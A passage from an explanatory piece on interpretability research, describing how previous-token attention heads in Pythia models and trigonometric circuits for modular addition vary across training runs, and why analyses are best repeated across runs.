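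Trott tested two of these on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia model. In every size, such heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, and somewhat earlier in larger models. Their position in the network varied much more. Similarly, different runs of the networks that learned modular addition used the same trigonometry with different frequencies. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend repeating an analysis across training runs and models to find out which parts of an explanation stay the same. If only the algorithm stays the same, a claim about particular heads or frequencies is too specific to generalise, even if it is correct for the network where it was found.
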